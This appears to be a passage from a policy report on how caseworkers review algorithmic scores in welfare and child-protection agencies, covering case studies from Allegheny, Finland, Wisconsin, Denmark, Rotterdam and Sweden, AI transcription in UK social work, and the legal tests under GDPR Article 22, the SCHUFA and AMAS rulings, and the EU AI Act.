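Such evidence usually comes from very few cases. Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. The researchers watched screeners take 32 calls, but only seven led to a recommendation made with the tool. Supervisors made 14 decisions with it. One reversal among seven recommendations shows that the score can change a screener's mind, but the sample is too small to estimate how often it does. As in Douglas County, the researchers' presence may also have affected how staff behaved.

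### Information outside the system

Allegheny's decision records showed that staff often departed from wrong scores, but not how they managed it. Kawakami and colleagues saw screeners weigh facts that the software did not have. One screener set aside a parent's old criminal history because the parent had a clean record for the past decade and other signs of a new life. Another recalled that staff overrode a high score that seemed to come from a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff also screened in a report with a low score because the caller described worrying details about a visiting relative.

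These examples support the theory that staff caught wrong scores by checking them against other information. They cannot confirm that staff caught errors from the software fault this way, because the county had repaired the fault before the researchers visited. The examples also do not show that the screeners judged the families correctly. Repeated reports raise the score, and screeners sometimes concluded that separated parents were reporting each other out of spite. The screeners may often have been right, but a parent in a custody dispute can also report real abuse.

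Staff had to work out for themselves when to distrust the score. The county publishes detailed documents about the tool but deliberately told screeners little, because the tool's designers and administrators feared that staff would manipulate the data. Screeners made a game of guessing the score before they ran the tool. Some ran it again with a relative left out and compared the results. Screeners also discussed surprising scores across their open office, although the official procedure assigns only one screener and one supervisor to each report.

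Screeners correctly learned some of what affected the score, such as that earlier reports and younger children tend to raise it. But they also thought that families' welfare records still counted, which had not been true since November 2018. They believed that every extra person on a report raised the score, when extra children lowered it. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data. Screeners' distrust of the score therefore rested partly on knowledge and partly on guesswork. Keeping the score's workings secret did not entirely prevent manipulation either, since one participant was reluctant to enter too many allegations if they might raise the score unfairly.

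An official who never speaks to the client has much less information to check a case against. Finland's national insurance institution, Kela, took over basic social assistance from municipal welfare offices in 2017. About 80 per cent of applications arrived digitally in 2022, and Kela also processes the rest without face-to-face contact. Tuomola and Saikkonen (2026), in *Challenges for individual assessment in digitalised welfare administration*, examined three government bills and six versions of Kela's guidelines. They did not observe officials, so their study covers only what the instructions allowed.

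They focused on cuts to the benefit of people who refuse work or neglect other duties without a valid reason. Until February 2026, Kela could cut the benefit by up to 20 per cent the first time and up to 40 per cent after repeated refusals. By law, a cut could last at most two months at a time and could not endanger the minimum needed for a dignified life. To judge whether a cut would endanger that minimum, an official has to know something about how the person lives. But Kela had no access to social services' data when it took over, and neither the bills nor the guidelines explained how to make the judgement from digital records.

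The guidelines and software could also make a cut last longer. Under the 2018 guidelines, later decisions would copy the reduced amount by default, so an official who did nothing would continue the cut. In August 2023, Kela removed the wording that implied continuous cuts and told officials more firmly to use discretion. However, the same revision dropped the instructions about cuts below the maximum. It also required recipients to give their side in writing instead of by telephone, although a call was one of the few ways an official could have learned something that was not already on the form. Cuts increased significantly in 2023 and have continued to follow fixed percentages, so Tuomola and Saikkonen suggest that the discretion may be largely symbolic. The increase could also reflect more refusals.

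### Managers' expectations

In Allegheny, staff sometimes had the information to challenge a score but agreed with it against their own judgement. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the tool's mandatory screen-ins. Staff didn't know whether the team had set an acceptable rate, but they felt that they had exceeded an unspoken limit in some months. One supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

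Staff also had to explain each of these overrides in writing. The tool's designers intended this to encourage reflection, and the text box was partly a way for staff to report scores that looked wrong. Staff found the task tedious and often heard nothing back. When they did get a reply, it sometimes just explained why the score was right. Some stopped commenting, and staff believed they now disagreed with the tool less than before. If they are correct, a falling override rate could reflect resignation as much as growing trust.

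Caseworkers' workload also gave supervisors a reason to screen reports out, since caseworkers had to investigate every report screened in. One screener estimated that following the tool every time would require at least 50 per cent more caseworkers. Caseworkers sometimes complained about investigations that a supervisor had approved only because of pressure to follow the score, and these decisions were hard to explain to them because they could not see the score. The researchers watched one supervisor screen out a report with a score of 13 to avoid burdening caseworkers, a decision that in the county's records would look like a judgement about the child's risk.

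### Changing the answers to get a workable result

Workarounds like those in Poland's job centres were common at a private agency in Wisconsin that provides child welfare services for the state. Saxena and Guha observed 80 team meetings there and interviewed 20 people. One of the agency's tools, Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS), began as a 104-item questionnaire for helping people discuss a foster child's needs and plan care. Policymakers later expanded its use, and an algorithm now uses the answers to recommend mental health services, choose one of five levels of foster care and calculate how much foster parents are paid.

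CANS covers only the past 30 days, but one foster child had a severe mental health crisis around the holidays every year, during which a foster parent had to give up work to provide full-time care. Staff raised the child's scores in advance so that support would be available. When the algorithm recommended a residential centre that had no room, staff also altered scores so that they could place the child elsewhere.

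Staff also changed the answers to keep foster parents' payments from falling. They repeat the assessment every six months, and the payment falls if the child has improved, so foster parents who help a child recover lose income. Because good foster homes are scarce and the agency needs to keep them, staff exaggerated children's needs to keep placements going. New caseworkers learned from experienced colleagues how to get a higher payment without attracting attention.

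Saxena and Guha call this "repair work", the extra labour of making a faulty process usable. A programme director at the agency denied that staff were gaming the algorithm, arguing that their job is to interpret policy and bend it where necessary to help people. This is a good argument for preparing for a crisis that staff know is coming, but a weaker one for giving in to foster parents who demand the rate they received for a previous child, which supervisors said also happened.

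Some children went to therapy they did not need because their scores were exaggerated, and the data no longer described children's needs accurately. Any evaluation of CANS that used those data, or any new system trained on them, would partly reflect the exaggeration.

### Professional confidence

The Wisconsin agency also built a much simpler tool, which most of its staff appreciated. The tool, 7ei (short for "seven essential ingredients"), gives a team seven areas to discuss and score, including the child's relationships and the caregivers' capacity. It tracks how the scores change rather than predicting an outcome. If a child's ability to cope with traumatic triggers gets worse, for example, the team consults a clinical supervisor and agrees on what to do.

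To make 7ei work, the agency trained staff in the trauma theory behind it, paid for specialist supervision and set up meetings where experienced colleagues advised frontline staff. Only one member of each team learned the scoring rules, which left the others free to talk. The meetings gave newcomers knowledge they would otherwise have had little time to acquire, since most case managers leave within two years.

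Saxena and Guha report that 7ei led to better outcomes in some cases. But they had no comparison group, and the training and meetings might have helped just as much without the tool. One supervisor said she got the most out of the conversations. The researchers also sought out experienced staff, so they interviewed eight supervisors but only two case managers. New caseworkers, whom the meetings were partly meant to help, had little chance to say whether the meetings helped them.

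In Denmark, caseworkers hoped AI advice would strengthen their position with other people. For *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021) held a workshop with about 35 caseworkers from different public services. The participants discussed a fictional jobseeker with arthritis and early signs of depression, then voted on what an algorithm should do in four decisions, though not everyone voted.

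| Decision | Algorithm may decide | Algorithm may advise | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request medical records | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Begin with a gentle internship | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Judge whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Move to a less demanding internship | 1 | 13 | 7 |

Job centres pay for medical documentation, and managers have to approve the cost. Caseworkers thought an algorithm's recommendation would help them justify the cost. They also imagined using one to persuade a jobseeker that a proposed internship had helped most people in the same situation. One caseworker wanted this kind of advice but did not want the system to archive it, because he was still the specialist. A superior could have compared an archived recommendation with his decision.

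Caseworkers who use the tool's advice to support their requests may not review it carefully. If a recommendation helps a caseworker get her client a specialist's report, she has little reason to look for its faults. If the tool recommends against the report, she might ignore the recommendation, or her manager might use it to refuse the money.

Flügge and colleagues did not observe anyone using advice in this way. During nine hours of observation in a job centre, they found that caseworkers struggled to understand a real algorithm that predicted long-term unemployment. Its value was unclear to them and to jobseekers. A caseworker would find it hard to win an argument by citing a prediction she could not explain.

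Later interviews also gave reason to doubt the workshop votes. Nine participants had considered requesting medical records simple enough to leave to an algorithm. But caseworkers explained that they had to time the request carefully because a jobseeker could take it as a sign of distrust. Only nine or ten of the workshop participants had worked in job centres, and the others may not have thought of this problem.

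### Time spent on the system and time saved by it

A tool meant to save time can also create work. In *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing (2026) describes a data dashboard that Rotterdam introduced for the work coaches who help benefit recipients find jobs. The dashboard shows coaches which clients lack a CV or a recent appointment and lets them search for people who match a vacancy, but it does not recommend decisions. Kersing shows how pressure to complete these records can affect meetings with clients.

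Kersing drew on 34 interviews and about nine hours of observation from autumn 2021. Each coach had around 120 clients, though coaches considered 80 manageable. Every week they received a list of the data missing from their files. Some said they filled in everything the dashboard required at the first meeting with a client and only got to know the person at the second. Coaches estimated that dashboard-related administration took 70 to 80 per cent of their time.

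Coaches who saw personal contact as the heart of their job postponed the data entry or did as little of it as possible. Others liked the overview of their clients, and most people Kersing interviewed agreed that the dashboard helped them notice anyone they had not seen for months. But even complete data could be misleading. One team manager pointed out that the dashboard could show that a coach had asked about education, but not whether the client had felt heard. The city had only just introduced the dashboard, and the pandemic had increased caseloads, so some of these problems may have eased later.

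According to Stockholm University's *Outcomes of robot process automation support in practical work with social assistance*, software in many Swedish municipalities does part of the investigation of a social assistance application and proposes a decision, which a social worker may then review. *The Role of Discretion from the Perspective of Social Work Professionalism*, based on interviews and policy documents from five municipalities, finds that automation can free up time. If it does, managers have to decide how to use that time.

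Two small Swedish municipalities introduced automation to save time but ended up with different systems. The one that started several years earlier has software that proposes decisions. In the other, the software mainly transfers online applications into the caseworkers' system, and the caseworkers still make the assessment. Managers and staff justified automation as a way to get more people into work or to build better relationships with them. The time saved went into handling more applications or spending longer with clients, but staff did not see this as improving service quality.

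If an office uses the time to take on more applications, its caseworkers have no more time to check each proposal. Longer meetings with clients could improve review, because a client might mention something that the application left out.

### Checking a written draft

Saving time is also a large part of the appeal of AI tools that write up social workers' meetings. The tools transcribe a conversation and can draft a summary for the case file. Local authorities in the UK have adopted them quickly, and CARE (2026) puts the number using them for social care at 85. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies data and AI, interviewed 39 social work staff in 17 authorities. According to CASCAIDr (2026), the research took place in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025.

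*Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that many social workers said the tools saved them time, but that their views on accuracy and on who was responsible for oversight varied widely. Safeguards were also inconsistent, and there was no consensus on when to use the tools, according to *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (Information for Practice, 2026). Two social workers could therefore check similar drafts very differently, each believing they had done enough.

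The errors can be serious. CARE mentions gibberish, false details and mistaken warnings of suicidal thoughts in people's records. Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for inaccurate notes. Yet the institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. Interviews can show that practices and opinions differ, but not how many errors social workers miss. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the final notes with recordings of the meetings.

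To review a score, a screener compares a single number with her own view of the family, but a draft about a home visit might contain 40 statements to check. If each statement had an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, about a third of drafts would contain at least one error.

The social worker was at the meeting, so she can recognise a false statement, whereas a screener cannot tell from a score of 16 that it should have been 12. But she has to read the draft carefully while she still remembers the conversation. If a mother says that she could not cope after her father died last year, and the draft states that she cannot cope, the error is easy to miss because the sentence sounds plausible. Omissions are even harder to notice because there is no wrong sentence to spot. She could catch most errors by replaying an hour-long meeting, but that could take longer than writing the note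 herself.

A manager would also find it harder to monitor this kind of review. A social worker edits a draft rather than overriding it, so unless the system keeps the original, nobody can tell how much she corrected, if anything. Other people then rely on the edited note, as the Danish caseworkers whom Flügge and colleagues observed did when they used their colleagues' earlier notes to assess a case. A caseworker who was not at the meeting and later reads that the mother cannot cope has little reason to doubt a note that a social worker has approved.

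## What the law counts as human review

Under European data protection law, a decision can count as fully automated even if a caseworker signs it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a benefit has a legal effect, and a profile that excludes a jobseeker from most training courses probably affects her significantly.

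An agency cannot avoid Article 22 by adding someone who merely confirms the output. A person's involvement counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant information. Polish caseworkers with four minutes for an interview had the authority, but hardly any time to consider what was not on the form.

Fully automated decisions are still lawful if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises them and includes suitable safeguards. Welfare agencies will usually need such a law, because they rarely have a contract with applicants and people who need money for rent are hardly free to refuse consent.

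### When a score is itself the decision

The leading case on Article 22 concerns credit rather than welfare. A lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients made the decisions. The regulator in the state of Hesse took no action, so she went to court. The German judges referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

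In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The effect was significant because, as the German court had found, a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Calculating a score is therefore itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it.

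The Court worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank generally could not. Welfare agencies can divide knowledge in the same way. Poland's labour ministry knew how its profiling tool awarded points, but the caseworkers who confirmed the profiles did not.

The judgment also matters for agencies that rely on a national law to automate decisions. Article 22 expressly lists three rights only for automation based on contract or consent: to obtain human intervention, to give one's point of view and to contest the decision. The Court held that a law authorising automated decisions must also provide at least these rights, along with measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination.

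### The Austrian jobseeker profile

Two weeks later, Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, applied this reasoning to a job centre tool called AMAS in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). AMAS estimated a jobseeker's chance of working for a certain number of days within a set period. It used details such as age, sex, education, health and caring duties to sort people into three groups. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, those with low chances could still use 90 to 95 per cent of support measures, but not expensive specialised training.

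Austria's data protection authority prohibited AMAS in 2020, but a lower court lifted the ban because counsellors had the final say. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof rejected that reasoning, since the bank also had the final say in the SCHUFA case. Training and instructions might show that counsellors did not rely on the score alone, but the score could still be decisive. The lower court had to establish what else counsellors considered and how much weight they gave it.

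In September 2025 the lower court again ruled for the employment service, this time with more detailed findings. It found that counsellors always interviewed the jobseeker before assessing her chances, and had to depart from the score when their own assessment differed. The software could not overwrite their corrections. Counsellors could see an explanation of each classification and ask a designated colleague in their office to check a doubtful one. The service also monitored corrections so that it could intervene if a counsellor routinely accepted the score. The court concluded that counsellors' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature".

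These are sensible arrangements, and most of them address conditions missing in Poland. But they mainly describe how the service had organised review. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations, and the court replied that nothing indicated counsellors would do so despite the guidelines and controls. Records of counsellors' decisions would have been better evidence on this point. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service never made AMAS compulsory, had to delete the data and has abandoned the project, so nobody will learn whether review would have worked as the court expected.

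### A profile that caseworkers almost never override

Polish caseworkers changed only 0.58 per cent of profiles in the first half-year, and the profile determined what help a jobseeker could get. A court applying the SCHUFA reasoning to such a tool would therefore have good grounds to treat the profile itself as the decision.

The override rate would not be conclusive, however. Suppose caseworkers in each of two offices accept 994 of 1,000 profiles recommended by a tool. In the first office, they would have chosen the same profile in 980 cases without the tool, so it may have changed as few as 14 decisions. In the second, they would have chosen the same profile in only 600 cases, so it changed at least 394. "Draws strongly" describes the second office much better than the first, even though their override rates are identical. The Court of Justice set no percentage, and it did not have to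 distinguish agreement from influence because it took the finding about banks from the German court.

A caseworker who works around the tool by filling in the form to produce the profile she wants has arguably made the decision herself, even though the log shows that she accepted the computer's recommendation. Article 22 might then not apply, and the jobseeker would face a human decision with no recorded reasons.

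Whether a decision counts as reviewed by a human can also differ between recommendations from the same tool. Swedish caseworkers followed nearly all recommendations to let someone search for work alone, but fewer than half of those for a programme. The score therefore came closer to determining the outcome for people recommended no help, who have the most reason to want a proper review.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

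The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on those who supply and use "high-risk" AI systems, even when a person makes the final decision. High-risk uses include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. This can include profiling that determines a jobseeker's access to help. It is less clear that it includes a child protection score, because an investigation is not obviously a benefit or a service.

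Article 14 concerns the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and Article 26 the "deployer", here the welfare agency.

| Subject | Provider (Article 14) | Agency (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Enable overseers to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Choose overseers with the necessary competence and training |
| Power | Enable them to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system | Give them the necessary authority and support |
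| Automation bias | Enable them to remain aware of it | No separate duty, but the agency must follow the provider's instructions |
| Data | No duty in this article | Ensure that data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Monitoring | Enable overseers to detect anomalies | Monitor the system, report risks and suspend use if necessary |

The duty on automation bias is modest, because an overseer who knows about the bias can still miss errors, and Polish caseworkers let results stand that they believed were wrong. The requirement to give overseers authority and support is more promising, because it could cover protection from reprisals and a manageable caseload. However, Article 26 does not specify how many cases one overseer may handle, so an agency, a regulator and a court could each interpret "necessary support" differently.

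The duties in Articles 14 and 26 will not apply to the listed uses until 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The original date was 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025 as part of its "digital omnibus", and the EU published the resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), nine days before the original deadline. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. The 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 for systems already in use.

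The same regulation weakened a duty already in force. Agencies had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The stricter training requirement for overseers in Article 26 remains, but agencies have another year to comply.

The AI Act also leaves out programs that only carry out rules people wrote, including some of the tools that have done the most harm. It covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Australia's Robodebt calculation and needs calculators such as Belgium's REDI would probably fall outside it. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit, so a debt notice that nobody checked would be an automated decision however simple the arithmetic.

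Article 22 therefore remains the main EU rule on nominal review for now. The Commission has proposed separate changes to the GDPR, but Austria's data protection authority expected negotiations to take at least two to three years (Datenschutzbehörde, *Newsletter Nr. 3/2025*, 2025).

### The British and American rules

Britain kept Article 22 of the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. If staff almost never changed the profile, as in Poland, the decision would therefore be more likely to count as solely automated, although the Act sets no threshold.

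In Britain, failing the test has milder consequences than in the EU. Since 5 February 2026, a British agency has generally been able to automate significant decisions if it informs people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The lawyer Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which matter in many disability claims. Public Law Project objected, in its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, that people whose decisions don't involve such data would lose the right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement.

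The general rules that cover benefits require only "human intervention" at the appeal stage, whereas parallel rules for law enforcement data, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), apply the test of meaningful involvement there too. A welfare agency might therefore argue that a second official who quickly confirms the output is enough. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, takes the stricter view that review must be timely, meaningful and competent.

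Ministers can also decide by regulation whether a particular kind of human involvement counts as meaningful. They could use this power to accept or rule out approvals that take seconds.

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22 and relies more on hearings. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must have a hearing before a state ends their benefits. The decision-maker must be impartial, rely on the evidence presented and give reasons. Federal rules on food assistance also guarantee a hearing to households that dispute a decision. They require states to use public employees hired on merit to certify who is eligible, but this requirement does not limit how much those employees may rely on software.

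In April 2025, White House memorandum M-25-21 required federal agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, train the people who operate it, and provide human oversight and appeals. It did not bind the states and counties that run most welfare offices, so it did not cover Allegheny's hotline staff, who work for the county. Families also cannot demand a hearing about a risk score if they do not know it exists.

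### Rules about the reviewer and rules about the result

Most of these provisions regulate whether a qualified person takes part in a decision. Under them, a government can require oversight without evidence that it works, which is close to what Green criticised. Every caseworker in the invented Millbrook office, where review did more harm than good, could have the training and authority that Article 26 requires. Their overrides would also help to show that the tool was not decisive.

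The SCHUFA test could encourage bad overrides. An agency that fears a court will call its score decisive has a reason to raise its override rate, and the easiest way is to urge caseworkers to disagree with the score more often. The Swedish results suggest that a judge who treats a high override rate as proof of good review would be rewarding bad overrides.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A regulator could take this to mean that providers and agencies need evidence that overseers catch errors, which is much harder to collect than certificates of competence. But the article does not specify how many errors overseers should catch or how to measure this.

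Agencies also have to monitor their systems, and people can appeal. Monitoring can expose a faulty rule that no single reviewer would notice, such as income averaging. But the monitoring duty in Article 26 covers the operation of the system, so an agency could meet it by tracking software failures and complaints without checking whether its caseworkers' overrides were right.

Appeals examine the decision itself, so they come closer to testing the result, but they reach only some errors. If an office makes 100 wrong decisions, 60 of them against the applicant, and one in ten of those applicants appeals, only six of the 100 errors will be appealed. Nobody appeals against an overpayment they haven't noticed, and a child cannot appeal when a hotline wrongly screens out a report about them. Some people also have no suitable appeal, as in Poland, where the Constitutional Tribunal saw no constitutional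 need for a separate way to contest a profile.

Relying on the GDPR for appeals is also difficult because its rights to human intervention and to contest a decision apply only to automated decisions. Once an agency persuades a court that its caseworkers really decide, the applicant loses these rights and has to use the ordinary appeals under national law. This makes sense if the caseworkers' review is good, but the court may have established only that it was substantial. The AI Act partly compensates by giving applicants a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision, even where a caseworker made the final decision.

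Monitoring and appeals therefore fill part of the gap, mostly for people who know that a decision has harmed them. The largest remaining part is the recommendations that caseworkers accept and nobody challenges. To find errors there, an agency would have to check a sample of those recommendations, and none of these rules clearly requires that.

### What the rules leave to local offices

A legal test based on how much a tool influences decisions can give different answers for the same tool in different places. The Polish profile could have counted as the decision in offices where staff never changed it, but only as advice in offices where they treated it as part of a broader assessment. Article 22 does not specify whether a court should judge the tool nationally, office by office or case by case. Austria's data protection authority had argued that some counsellors might rely on the score alone,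 but the 2025 ruling was based largely on national guidelines and on roles that every office had to fill. A jobseeker whose office ignored those guidelines would probably have to prove that it had done so.

Responsibility for an automated system can be divided among municipalities. If each municipality runs the software itself, each is a separate deployer under Article 26 of the EU AI Act and must monitor its own use, but none has to compare its decisions with those of other municipalities. The provider must collect information on how the system performs after sale and may see data from many offices, but its duty concerns whether the system complies with the Act, not whether similar clients receive similar help.

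The duty to use relevant and representative data comes closest to addressing the differences in data entry between offices in Poland. However, two caseworkers can interpret a jobseeker's remark about working evenings in opposite ways and both enter relevant answers. Uniform instructions would reduce that variation, but Article 26 does not require them.

The law on human review has even less bearing on local ceilings and eligibility rules. Offices A and B could each employ a trained caseworker with full authority to override the calculator and still pay the café worker very different amounts. The GDPR's preamble, which the Court of Justice cited in the SCHUFA case, warns against discriminatory effects based on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but it does not list the town where someone lives.

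## How an agency can organise review and test it

European law requires an agency to ensure that its overseers have competence, authority and support, but the agency has to work out how much time a case needs and whether they are finding errors. Two documents from September 2025 offer advice. The EDPS paper on human oversight covers automated decisions in general. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) concentrate on public benefits in *Rethinking the Loop*, which they wrote for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital rights organisation, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which supports advocates for benefit recipients. Good evidence supports some of the conditions for effective review, but others rest mostly on expert opinion.

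### What caseworkers need

The best-supported condition is that caseworkers have information the system lacks. Allegheny's hotline staff, who had such information, often departed from wrong scores in the right direction, while the Italian and German professionals who had only the software's information did not prevent discrimination. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), 14 of 20 interviewees said that CANS, the child welfare questionnaire that Wisconsin staff worked around, left out much of what they considered relevant, such as trauma and social support. Caseworkers therefore need the original documents and a way to contact the client.

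Reviewers also need enough time, which Polish caseworkers with four-minute interviews did not have. The research on time is mostly indirect. The EDPS, citing a paper on aviation, says time pressure can make automation bias worse, but no experiment in a welfare office shows how many minutes are enough. Saxena and Guha point out that American child welfare agencies turned to algorithms because they had scarce resources, heavy workloads and high staff turnover. Agencies with these problems may therefore be the most eager to adopt a tool and the least able to check it.

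Staff need to know what a score means. Douglas County's caseworkers took an 8 out of 20 as a sign of uncertainty when it meant fairly low risk. Explaining each recommendation, however, does not always help and can do harm. Explanations did not increase Dutch police officers' trust, and the EDPS describes an experiment with 220 clinicians, who chose less accurately when the software recommended the wrong antidepressant and gave a simple, limited explanation. The EDPS nevertheless sees advantages in systems simple enough to follow from start to finish, such as decision trees. For a welfare office, a list of what the tool leaves out may be more useful than a list of reasons for its answer, because it shows caseworkers what to check themselves.

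Staff need the authority to depart from a recommendation in practice as well as under the rules. According to the EDPS, some local managers in Poland discouraged or even prohibited overrides that national policy allowed. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022) cites a finding that frontline workers sought a supervisor's approval to override an algorithmic decision they thought was wrong. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to write down whether staff may replace a result entirely or only adjust it by a certain margin. These observations show that staff hold back when they lack authority, but not how many more errors they would correct if they had it.

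Accepting the tool's output and overriding it should take about the same effort, though the evidence for this is thin. One sign that extra work discourages overrides comes from only 41 reports in Allegheny, and in Poland overrides stayed rare even after the ministry supplied ready-made justifications. The guidance does not ask for equal effort. The EDPS suggests that staff might have to explain a rejection but does not suggest the same for an acceptance. An agency that wants reasons could ask for one sentence in both cases, or for a fuller note on a random tenth of all decisions.

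Staff in both Poland and Allegheny worried about being blamed for departing from the tool, so this fear probably discourages overrides. Support for a remedy comes mostly from expert opinion. The EDPS recommends that after a failure, an organisation look for causes in the system's design, procedures and workload before blaming the person who approved the output. None of the studies described so far tested whether such a policy makes caseworkers more willing to disagree with the tool.

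The last condition is a way for overrides to lead to repairs of the tool. Without one, staff may stop reporting doubtful scores, as some of Allegheny's screeners did. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of a tool that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. They argue that caseworkers should not have to correct its results for one client after another when someone with more authority could correct the tool. This too is expert opinion, but the reasoning is hard to dispute. An agency could assign each report of a suspected fault to a named person and set a deadline for a reply.

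### Two views of oversight

The EDPS takes four necessary conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The overseer must have the means to intervene, the relevant information, the power to override when appropriate, and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to preventing harm. The EDPS concentrates on the moment when a person can still stop an output from taking effect. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also cover the stages before and after that moment.

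| Question | EDPS | Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban |
|---|---|---|
| When should oversight happen? | Mainly while the system is in use | From the first idea for a system until its retirement |
| What role do affected people have? | They give feedback and can appeal | They help decide whether and how to use the system |
| What if there are too many cases? | Check a sample, with more checks where risk is high | Add staff as cases increase, and be very cautious about adopting a system without enough of them |
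| Who checks the reviewers? | Outside auditors and second reviewers | Senior staff, who investigate sudden changes in overrides |

The wider view fits the evidence on local differences better, because much of the difference between two offices arises before a caseworker sees a recommendation. In the invented case of the café worker, a panel of benefit recipients could have objected to Office A's standard rent when managers chose it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban would give such a panel formal powers, including at least the power to obtain information from the agency and its contractors. They would also pay its members without counting the money against their benefits. Kersing similarly argues that a digital welfare state cannot be just unless citizens' experiences are part of its design, implementation and evaluation.

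It is unknown whether participation leads to fewer wrong decisions. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban drew on a workshop with advocates, officials, experts and recipients. They acknowledge a "dearth of research" on what oversight should look like in practice and say it is unclear what training reviewers need. The EDPS takes many of its examples from medicine, aviation and self-driving cars, where errors often become obvious sooner than in a benefit office. Both documents recommend monitoring whether oversight works, but neither gives a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers should catch.

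### Helping someone contest a result

People outside the agency can also find errors if they understand what they are challenging. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) designed an interface to help social counsellors understand and contest the results of a welfare fraud detection system. They studied what information counsellors needed, turned those needs into requirements, and evaluated rough designs, then more finished ones.

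Counsellors prioritised procedural information and tools for exploring the system's predictions. If software has flagged a client for fraud, for example, a counsellor may need to know who decides next and how to object before she needs to know how much each factor counted. She might then change one entry to see whether the prediction depends on it. Explanations could suggest grounds for a challenge and help counsellors talk to clients, but they had to be short, easy to understand and sensitive to how the news would affect the client.

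Schmude and colleagues also found that conversational explanations let counsellors ask what they wanted to know. *Explainability and Contestability for the Responsible Use of Public Sector AI* (Schmude, 2025) describes an earlier study with a similar result. Thirty people in Vienna received an explanation of AMAS, the Austrian jobseeker profile, as text, as a dialogue or with interactive controls. Participants welcomed the dialogue, while those given the text tended to forget it or struggled to apply it.

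A design study can show what counsellors find useful, but to learn whether the interface gets more false suspicions withdrawn, an agency would have to compare the outcomes of challenges with and without it. The interface also helps only people who reach a counsellor. Schmude warns that contestation can create an excessive administrative load, a concern for an office that already lacks time for review. The agency could limit this load by treating several successful challenges with the same cause as a fault in the tool and searching for everyone else the fault affected.

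### Minutes needed and minutes available

An agency can find out whether careful review is possible by comparing the time it takes with the time staff have. To estimate how long it takes, a manager could time a few experienced caseworkers as they review closed cases without a queue. The time staff currently spend on review is a poor guide because it may depend more on the length of the queue than on what the cases require.

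Suppose an office receives 900 recommendations a month.

| Recommendation | Number a month | Minutes for each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, and the records agree | 600 | 8 | 4,800 |
| Records conflict or are incomplete | 200 | 35 | 7,000 |
| Refuse, cut or stop a benefit | 100 | 60 | 6,000 |
| **All** | **900** | | **17,800** |

The office has six caseworkers. After meetings, telephone calls and paperwork, each has two hours a day for review, 20 days a month. Together they have 14,400 minutes a month, 3,400 fewer than the office needs. Making up the difference would take about 1.4 more caseworkers. A manager who looks only at the average may think there is time to spare, because 14,400 minutes divided by 900 recommendations is 16 minutes each, twice what a routine case needs.

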